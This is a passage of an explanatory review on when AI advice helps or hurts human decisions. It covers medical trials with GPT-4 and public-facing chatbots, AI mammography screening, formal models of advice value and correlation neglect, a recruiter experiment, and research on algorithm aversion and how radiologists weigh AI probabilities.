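The model also had better instructions when it worked alone. The researchers refined a prompt in advance and entered it with the full case and questions, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts. Of the 50 physicians, 29 used such chatbots less than once a month or had used one at most once. Some physicians may have failed to get good advice from GPT-4, and others may have rejected good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not test either explanation.

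*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports a second trial by many of the same researchers, on decisions about treatment and further tests. This time the model did help. The 46 physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the 46 without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it runs from about 9 points in the model's favour to 7 in the physicians'. The trial therefore shows augmentation, but not whether the physicians improved on GPT-4's answers or made them slightly worse.

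Some of the gain came from writing more, because the graders gave credit for good answers and took nothing off for bad ones. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time alone left a gain of 5.4 points. In a separate check, the two groups' answers looked about equally likely to harm a patient.

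The two trials used different cases and scoring, and gave physicians information in different ways. For that reason, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, warns against concluding that GPT-4 is generally more useful for treatment decisions than for diagnosis.

Users who know less about the subject can gain far more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did.

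### Members of the public with chatbots

The least knowledgeable users do not always gain the most from chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots did not help patients more than they help students. In the trial, which ran from August to October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant.

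Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full written case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The trial detected no difference between their choice of action and the control group's, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. This counts as impairment, at least if a person using a search engine counts as working alone.

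Part of the loss came from users giving the models incomplete information. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition only 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. Each model did so over 90% of the time when given the full case. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those users supplied more later.

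The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users lost even more after receiving the advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone choosing from the suggestions at random.

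The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so users could have roughly doubled their score by copying down every condition the model mentioned. Outside the trial, a patient with a longer list of possible illnesses would still have to decide whether to call an ambulance.

The failure therefore came both from what users told the models and from what they did with the answers. Better models may fix the first problem more easily than the second. GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and the GPT-4 used in the trials with doctors are far behind the best current models. A newer chatbot might notice that important symptoms are missing and ask about them, and might give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. But Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether models that score higher when tested alone will help users make better decisions.

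### Written cases and real patients

All of these chatbot trials used written cases, which probably makes the model alone look better than it would in a clinic. Before GPT-4 saw a case in the diagnostic trial, clinicians had interviewed and examined a patient, ordered tests and summarised the results. In a clinic, someone still has to gather the facts and decide which to pass on. Goh and colleagues say their results do not justify letting a language model diagnose patients without a doctor.

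In the trial with the public, the same models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, but about 69% of the time when their information came from a layperson. A doctor would presumably describe a case better than a layperson, but perhaps not as well as a carefully edited summary would. Some of the gap between "model alone" and "person with model" in these trials therefore comes from differences in what the model was told.

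Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing each patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not predict the situations in which real people would struggle to name one.

The objection is weaker against comparisons between people with a model and people without one, because both groups see the same edited case. It also does not apply to the bail judges or the parts retailer's merchants, who made real decisions and still did worse than the tools they overrode.

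The best evidence from real patients comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

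Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but chance could explain the difference. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, from a large trial with real consequences. It can't show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI system alone. The results are equally compatible with the system catching 75% or 85% of the cancers by itself, with as few false alarms as it and the radiologists had together. At 75%, the combination did better than either would have alone, but at 85%, the radiologists made the results worse. The trial also can't separate the benefit of marking suspicious areas from the benefit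 of sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers, which doesn't depend on how well a radiologist weighs the system's advice.

Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, included the missing comparison with AI alone. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (interval 0% to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (interval 7% fewer to 4% more). The higher detection with a radiologist may reflect complementarity. Establishing that the radiologist improved on the AI would also require comparing how many healthy women each procedure recalled, because a procedure that recalls more women for further tests will usually find more cancers.

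## What a recommendation adds to what the user already knows

In the diagnostic trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians did, but access to it raised their scores by only about 2 points. Results like this look strange in light of decision theory, which implies that free information cannot, on average, harm an ideal *Bayesian* decision-maker. Such a person revises her probabilities correctly as evidence arrives and then chooses the option with the best expected outcome, so she gives useful advice the weight it deserves and ignores the rest.

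Real users can do worse than this because they misuse the advice, do not know how reliable it is, or respond to it by gathering less evidence of their own. Each problem now has a mathematical theory, though only some have been tested much.

### The value of advice to a particular user

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal, which can be any piece of information, by how much it would reduce a person's average loss if she used it as well as possible. For a signal S,

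v(S) = (lowest average loss without any signal) − (lowest average loss with S).

The value is never negative, because she could always ignore S. Let H stand for everything the user knows and A for the model's advice. The marginal value of the advice is then the amount it adds to H:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H).

Testing a model by itself measures something close to v(A), but a user who already makes good use of her own knowledge can gain at most v(A|H), which can be far smaller. A model that reads X-rays is valuable to someone who can't read them, but it may add almost nothing for a radiologist who has looked at the same image.

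The marginal value can also be far larger than v(A). Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and a model, relying on different evidence, each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify a risky treatment. If both flag the patient, the probability is 83.1%. Neither signal alone would change treatment, so v(A) and v(H) are both close to zero, but the two together are worth a lot.

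An ideal user gains the whole of v(A|H). To see what other users gain, suppose the task is to estimate a number Y and the loss is the squared error. Let d* be the best estimate anyone could make from H and A together, and let d be the estimate the user actually makes. Her error has two parts:

Y − d = (Y − d*) + (d* − d).

When this is squared and averaged, the product of the two parts averages to zero. If it did not, the error in d* would be partly predictable from H and A, and d* would not be the best estimate. The user's average loss is therefore the loss of an ideal user plus the average squared distance between d and d*. Subtracting it from the loss she would have without the model gives

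gain from the advice = v(A|H) − average of (d* − d)².

The last term is a penalty for misuse. Amin and colleagues prove the same split for a wider class of loss functions. Impairment occurs when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. A user who ignores the advice incurs a penalty equal to v(A|H), so she neither gains nor loses. She ends up worse off only if she responds to the advice badly, and a small mistake is enough if the advice contains little that is new to her.

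The split assumes that the user, when alone, already makes the best possible use of what she knows. Most of the bail judges did not. Advice that contains no new facts can still help such people by correcting how they weigh the facts they already know, so v(A|H) may understate what they could gain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues examine in detail a kind of misuse called *correlation neglect*, which means treating the advice as independent of one's own evidence when both are partly based on the same facts. Economists have repeatedly observed this mistake in experiments.

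A buyer estimates a house's value by averaging the prices of two similar houses sold nearby. A model then recommends a figure that is just the price of one of those two houses. She mistakes it for new evidence and averages all three numbers, which gives one sale two thirds of the weight and the other one third. If the two prices are equally reliable, her average squared error rises by 11%. If the model had instead used a third, equally reliable sale, the same averaging would have cut her average squared error by a third. The recommendation is equally accurate in both cases, and she can't tell them apart because an opaque recommendation doesn't show which facts it is based on.

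*Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the model's information that the user already has. It is 1 when the model uses a sale the user already knew about and 0 when the sale is new to her.

The full theory replaces the house sales with a large number of small clues about an unknown quantity. The user has seen some of the clues and the model has seen others. The strength of each side's evidence is its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error and grows with the number of clues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τH that of the user's clues and τA that of the model's. The user alone has an average loss of 1/(τ₀ + τH), and the model alone has 1/(τ₀ + τA). A user who weighs everything correctly except that she neglects the correlation has an average loss of

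1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The term 1/T is the loss she would have if she and the model really had no clues in common. The other term is the extra loss from overlap, which arises partly because she gets less new information from the model and partly because she counts some clues twice.

The table uses these formulas with τ₀ and τH both set to 1, so the user alone has a loss of 0.5. Lower numbers are better.

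| Precision of the model | Model alone | User with model, λ = 0.45 | User with model, λ = 0.67 | User with model, λ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| 1.15 | 0.465 | 0.422 | 0.473 | 0.514 |

When overlap is below one half, even a very weak model helps, because most of what it contributes is new. The user with the model does better than either alone until the model's precision passes the threshold

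τ_auto = [τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH))] / 4λ.

With an overlap of 0.45, the user's involvement makes the results worse than the model's alone once the model is more than about 1.55 times as precise as she is.

At intermediate levels of overlap, advice from a weak model increases the user's loss. The advice helps only when the model's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 when λ is 0.67. Complementarity then lasts until the precision reaches τ_auto, here about 1.10. The top row of the table shows a model too weak to help at this overlap. An ideal user would use its advice to reduce her loss from 0.500 to 0.483, a marginal value of 0.017. Double counting adds 0.024 to the real user's loss, which brings it to 0.507.

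The intermediate range ends at an overlap of

1/2 + τH / (2(τ₀ + τH)),

which is 0.75 in this example. Above that level, complementarity is impossible. The best arrangement is to leave the user alone while she is more precise than the model, and to use the model alone once it is more precise than she is. With an overlap of 0.85, she does worse with the model than without it at every strength the theory allows.

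Amin and colleagues argue that when a hospital buys a better model, the overlap between the model's clues and what doctors already know stays roughly constant, because a model that finds more clues in the same data finds familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportions. The overlap would change if the model got a new kind of data or doctors began paying attention to different things.

They conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if models keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. Whether that happens depends on how much of the relevant information a model can access. Their own theory allows for clues the model cannot access, such as things a doctor notices at the bedside. If the doctor has enough of those, the model can use every clue available to it and still fall short of the precision threshold.

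Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to future work, so a hospital can't yet look up which of these situations it is in. Correlation neglect leads people to rely on advice too heavily, but people can also misuse advice by relying on it too little, as the clinicians who read knee scans in Campagner and colleagues' data did.

### When the user does not know how good the advice is

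The user in that theory neglects the overlap, but she knows how precise the model is. Few users of an opaque model know this, particularly when a new version appears every few months. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a rational user can be sure of benefiting on average from advice of unknown quality.

For example, a scientist might want to predict the effects of possible experiments. The true effect is θ, her own prediction is φH and the model's is φAI. Each prediction is a multiple of the true effect plus normally distributed error. She can easily ask the model for thousands of predictions, see how much they vary and compare them with her own, but she would have to run the experiments to find out how well they match the true effects.

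Byun and Wilder therefore assume that she knows every variance and covariance except the covariance between the model's predictions and the truth. (A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high or low together.) She believes only that this one is at least some positive number δ. Her aim is to find a way of using the advice that beats her own predictions whatever the true value turns out to be. They prove that giving the advice some positive weight achieves this if and only if

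γ < δ · Var(φH|θ) / Var(φH).

Here γ is the highest possible value of Cov(φH, φAI|θ), which measures how far the scientist's and the model's errors go in the same direction for a given true effect. Var(φH|θ) is her noise, the variance of her predictions for a given true effect. The formula also requires her predictions to be scaled so that φH itself is her best estimate of θ.

For example, let Var(θ) = 1, Var(φH) = 0.5 and δ = 0.2. Since φH is the user's best estimate of θ, its covariance with θ equals its own variance, 0.5. Holding θ fixed then leaves φH with a variance of 0.5 − 0.5²/1 = 0.25. The limit on γ is therefore 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1.

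The guaranteed gain is the squared distance between γ and the limit, divided by Var(φAI). The scientist's average squared error without the model is 0.5. If the model's predictions also have a variance of 0.5 and γ is −0.1, so that the errors tend to go in opposite directions, she can be sure of reducing her error by at least 0.08, or 16%. If γ is 0.05, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.005, or 1%. If γ is 0.1 or above, she can't be sure of any reduction.

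Under these assumptions, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the model's predictions have a higher covariance with the truth, even in the worst case, than with the user's own predictions. In the example, γ reaches its limit when the covariance between the model's and the scientist's predictions is 0.2, the same as δ. The scientist can calculate that covariance from the predictions alone, but she has to take δ on trust. This makes it hard to benefit safely from a model that usually agrees with her, because the agreement may come from shared knowledge or shared mistakes.

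The difficulty disappears if she knows how good the model is. Any advice that contains information she lacks will then help her, even if that information is reliably wrong, because she can adjust in the opposite direction. Byun and Wilder find a similar condition for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment. The safe rule in these cases is to override the user's judgement only if the advice justifies doing so under every possibility she considers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved a related impossibility theorem for combining calibrated predictions.

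Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Both correlations are positive, which makes a guaranteed gain harder to achieve.

The ForecastBench correlation is hard to interpret because the human forecasts were so poor. Their average squared error was 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give an error of 0.25. Careful forecasters are unlikely to do this badly, so the correlation may not be typical of them. The lower correlation in the survey experiments, where people predicted better than the model, is probably a better guide for experts.

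Prompts that asked the model to correct human errors or to reason differently from other people seldom helped much. Only one prompt turned the correlation negative, and only on one of the two data sets. It asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, where the correlation fell from 0.216 to −0.338. The prompt also made the model less accurate, raising its average squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining the model's predictions with the human ones reduced the human error by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary prompt. These gains are small, but the less accurate version of the model was more useful to a person who already had good predictions.

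### When advice replaces the user's own effort

The theories of overlap and unknown reliability treat the user's knowledge as fixed. In many jobs, though, the user sees the advice before deciding how much to investigate. A doctor may see a risk score before she decides whether to order tests or read old records.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple rule for a user who can either accept the model's answer or work out her own. She accepts it whenever

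model's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − (cost of effort)/(reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

If a user earns $10 for a right answer, loses $10 for a wrong one and values avoiding the work at $2, she will accept the answer of a model that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she would be. This is sensible for her, but not for a patient or an employer who is harmed by the extra errors.

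In the basic version of the theory in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people work less as the AI does more, but still produce more. This version assumes that the AI is fully reliable and the worker's skill is fixed. The result may not hold if the AI is unreliable, or if workers' skills depend on how they work.

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt use the theory of *rational inattention*, in which attention takes effort and people use only as much as is worthwhile. Their machine gives the user accurate but incomplete information without any effort on her part. They prove that for yes-or-no questions where a correct yes and a correct no are equally valuable, the machine never makes her less accurate on average, although it can increase false alarms.

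The formulas in *Human and Machine* allow the following case. Of a hurried doctor's patients, 15% have a disease, but checking for it takes so much effort that she sends everyone home. She is right 85% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A machine then clears 70% of the patients with certainty, and half of the remaining 30% have the disease. Checking those patients is now worth the effort, and she diagnoses 80% of them correctly. Her overall accuracy rises to 94%, but she does more work and wrongly diagnoses the disease in 3% of all patients. According to the paper, machines increase effort in this way when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure.

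In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) extend the guarantee about accuracy to the quality of decisions in any problem with only two possible states of the world, whatever the options and stakes. They assume that the resources an investigation requires depend on how much uncertainty it removes. The guarantee fails with three possible states.

In their example, 30% of patients have a mild condition, and treating them is worth 1 each. Another 60% have a condition that treatment makes worse, and treating them is worth −3 each. The other 10% have a severe condition, and treating them is worth 3 each. Not treating a patient is worth 0. Without a model, the doctor investigates before she decides whether to treat. Her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and her investigations are worth −0.244.

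She then gets a model that identifies every severe case without error. She treats the severe patients, which is worth an average of 0.300 per patient across the whole group. Among the rest, an investigation could at best find a mild case, and treating one is worth only 1. That no longer justifies the cost, so she stops investigating and leaves them untreated. The value of her decisions falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. She is still better off, because she saves the 0.244 she used to spend on investigations.

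This doctor interprets the advice correctly and knows that it is completely reliable. The patients with the mild condition are worse off because she pays for the investigation and they don't. Advice can leave the doctor worse off too, under some other assumptions about the cost of investigating.

Chen and colleagues also give a general test. For each belief a user might start from, one can calculate the average value of her final decision after whatever investigation she then chooses. Advice replaces her original belief with one of several others, which average out to the original. The advice can never do harm if this value, plotted against her beliefs, is convex, which means that no point on the curve lies above a straight line between two others. In the treatment example, the value is 0.364 at the original belief, 3 when she knows the condition is severe and 0 when she knows it is not.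 Advice that tells her whether the condition is severe therefore lowers the average value from 0.364 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.300.

Advice can also redirect effort without stopping it. In another of their examples, a user sorts cases into three urgent categories, where a right answer is worth 30, and one routine category, where it is worth 5. Advice that a case is probably routine leads her to consider the routine category more and give less attention to telling the urgent ones apart. The value of her decisions falls by only 0.6%, so the example shows that such harm is possible but gives no reason to expect much of it. Under the same cost assumptions, the harm cannot occur when right answers are equally valuable in every category.

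Better advice does not reliably solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Perfect advice leaves nothing to investigate, but somewhat weaker advice may lead the user to stop investigating even though it is not an adequate substitute. Making advice easier to understand can do harm for the same reason, since a user who understands it with little effort may stop looking sooner.

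### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known test of this idea, a field experiment with professional recruiters. In Dell'Acqua's theory, which is simpler than Chen and colleagues', checking takes a fixed amount of effort and always reveals the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.15, a recruiter who thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of being suitable will check and be right. Once a model has made her 90% sure, checking would gain her only 0.10, so she skips it and is wrong in 10% of such cases.

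In this theory, people make perfect decisions with a useless model or a perfect one, and worse decisions with any model in between. Advice can therefore make decisions worse even though there are only two possible states. Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, because checking takes the same effort however uncertain the recruiter is.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, which an international survey of adult skills had measured, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI tool. The others had a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew its accuracy from the instructions. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the remaining 32. They could earn a bonus of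 up to $20 for accuracy.

For each tool, the table shows the average for recruiters without a tool plus that tool's estimated effect. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 to 10 and is highest when a recruiter is right and sure of it.

| Tool | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
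| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool did slightly better than those with the 85% tool. Chance could easily explain the difference in the share of right decisions (p = 0.52), and the evidence for a difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, although they did not open detectably more sections of it.

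Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while those with the 75% tool spent 50% longer. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better tool made recruiters less attentive, but a weaker tool may instead make people more careful than they would be without one.

Collins (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with the 85% tool relied on it too little, if anything. The tool would have got about 85% of the decisions right by itself, some 10 points more than the recruiters achieved with either imperfect tool. By overriding it, the recruiters who had it lost about 11 more right answers per 100 applications than they gained. His calculation applies to the yes-or-no decisions. The tool's confidence-weighted score can't be calculated, because the paper gives no confidence ratings for it.

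The results for the near-perfect tool support Collins. Recruiters knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they scored only about 85% with it. It improved the accuracy of highly experienced recruiters by about 11 points and that of the others by about 17, perhaps because experienced recruiters trusted their own judgement more. In Dell'Acqua's theory, distrust of the model can only improve decisions, because people who make an effort are always right. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so their distrust of a good tool could easily cause more errors than it prevented.

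Collins also points out that the wording of the instructions differed, as well as the percentages. They described the 85% tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% tool as performing "well" and making "some". Any of these words could have affected how carefully people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as reporting that recruiters with the better tool made worse decisions than those with no AI, but in the published table they did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain.

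The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate model can be less helpful to its users, and no evidence that an employer should choose a less accurate one. An employer who could use the 85% tool alone would do better than with either group of recruiters. If the law or company policy requires a person to decide, the weaker tool still has no clear advantage, since the two groups made almost the same number of right decisions and the group using the weaker tool spent considerably more time on them.

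Workers may choose to check less carefully than their employer wants, so the employer may have to pay them to do more. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds such a gap in theory even when people and AI work together perfectly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of maintaining people's effort can rise rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. This can happen with a simple bonus for each right answer. If the share of tasks the model gets wrong falls from 10% to 1%, careful checking can improve at most 1% of the results instead of 10%, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to make the same care worthwhile. Whether an employer should pay that much depends on how much damage the remaining errors would do.

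## How people weigh advice they cannot check

How much a user gains from a model's advice depends on how far she shifts her judgement towards it, and in which cases. Psychologists have measured this shift for decades, at first with human advisers. People usually shift less than they should. With an opaque model, they can also shift too far or in the wrong direction.

### Moving part of the way

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of it and then gives a final estimate. The participant's weight on advice is

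(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1840. Her adviser says 1880, and she settles on 1852. She moved 12 of the 40 years toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 12/40, or 0.3. The canal opened in 1869, so her error fell from 29 years to 17. Moving halfway would have cut it to 9.

Average weights of 0.2 to 0.3 are common in these experiments. Whether that is too low depends on the adviser. If the two estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the best weight on the advice is

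V₁ / (V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ is the judge's average squared error and V₂ is the adviser's. For two equally accurate people this gives 0.5, which halves the judge's average squared error. A weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%, so people lose little by discounting the advice of an equal.

People lose much more by discounting a model that is far better than they are. Suppose the judge's average squared error is 400 and the model's is 100. The best weight on the model's answer is 0.8, which brings her error down to 80. With a weight of 0.3, her error is 205, about twice what she would get by copying the model.

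The best-known explanation for the discounting comes from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice taking in decision making* (2000). People know the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's reasons, so they can see more support for their own view and stay close to it. If this is right, people can discount advice without being vain, and we would expect them to discount it heavily when the adviser is an opaque model.

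People may discount advice for reasons other than being unable to see the adviser's reasoning. They may believe that they are better judges than the adviser, or they may adjust too little from their own first estimate. Hidden reasoning also can't explain why people give different weights to advice from a person and advice from an algorithm when the reasoning behind both is equally hidden.

### Aversion and appreciation

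Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named people's reluctance to use algorithms that forecast better than they do *algorithm aversion*. Simmons and Massey describe the research in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. Participants chose between relying on an algorithm and relying on their own opinion. Those who had not seen the algorithm at work were willing to use it. After practice in which they saw it make mistakes, people no longer wanted to use it, even though its mistakes were smaller or rarer than their own. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. Massey thinks one reason is that people believe humans can improve while a model stays the same.

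In a second set of experiments, the three researchers let participants adjust the algorithm's forecasts. People who were told that a student would have a grade average of 3.2 did not want to be bound by that figure, but they accepted the algorithm if they could change its forecast by 0.1. Participants were willing to use the algorithm when they could move a forecast by about 5%, and more freedom did not make them more willing. Their adjustments usually made the forecasts worse, but only slightly when the limit was tight.

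*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that seem to show the opposite. Lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

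Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Dietvorst and his colleagues compared the algorithm with participants' own judgement, after participants had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues mostly compared it with another person's advice, and their participants had not seen it make mistakes. Even in the aversion experiments, people who had not seen the algorithm's errors were happy to choose it.

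Reliance also depends on the task. Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people forecasting stock prices relied less on advice from an algorithm than on the same kind of advice from a human. The terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" describe whether people rely on a model less or more than on a person, not whether they rely on it enough. A user who gives a person's advice a weight of 0.3 and a model's advice a weight of 0.45 shows algorithm appreciation, but she still relies on the model far too little if its accuracy justifies a weight of 0.8.

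### The same weight in every case

People can give an algorithm's advice about the right weight on average but the wrong weight in individual cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend towards *naive advice weighting*. They average their own prediction with the algorithm's and use the same weight each time, whether or not they have information about the case that the algorithm lacks.

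A hypothetical shop manager forecasts weekly sales with a model's help. In nine weeks out of ten she knows nothing special, and her own forecast has an average squared error of 400, against the model's 100. In the tenth week she knows about a local festival that is missing from the model's data, and her error is 100 against the model's 400. If the errors are independent, she should give the model a weight of 0.8 in ordinary weeks and 0.2 in festival weeks. The combined forecast would then have an average squared error of 80 in both kinds of week.

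If she has to use one weight throughout, the best she can choose is 0.74. The table shows what happens.

| | Ordinary week | Festival week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 400 | 100 | 370 |
| Model alone | 100 | 400 | 130 |
| Constant weight of 0.74 | 82 | 226 | 96 |
| Right weight for each week | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The constant weight is slightly too low in ordinary weeks and much too high in festival weeks. On average, the manager still does better with the model than either would alone, so this is complementarity. But in festival weeks, when her knowledge is most valuable, her error is more than twice what it would be if she ignored the model. If she gave the model a weight of 0.3, as she might a colleague, she would get festival weeks nearly right and do badly in the other nine.

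Telling her to trust the model more, or less, therefore can't solve the problem. She has to recognise which kind of week it is, and to do that she needs some idea of what the model already takes into account.

### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

The most thorough study of how experts weigh a model's advice is Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. In some cases they saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

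The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each abnormality without explaining it. The radiologists learned how it had performed in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients before they began. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. The five specialists could be wrong, but the main results held under several other reference standards.

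By this standard, the AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Yet access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' answers on average, whether or not they had the clinical history. The predictions did influence them, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. They also took about 4% longer with the predictions. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the standard by 4.0%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

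The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when they showed with confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worsened it when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal Bayesian would not do worse on average with the predictions in any of these groups.

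To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what each of them thought of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists therefore read 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The analysis uses odds, which are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It fits the radiologists' answers to the formula

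log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds),

where the AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal user has b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had in this formula, and their own evidence nearly full weight.

For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. She should raise her estimate to 50%, but with the estimated weights she raises it only to about 30%.

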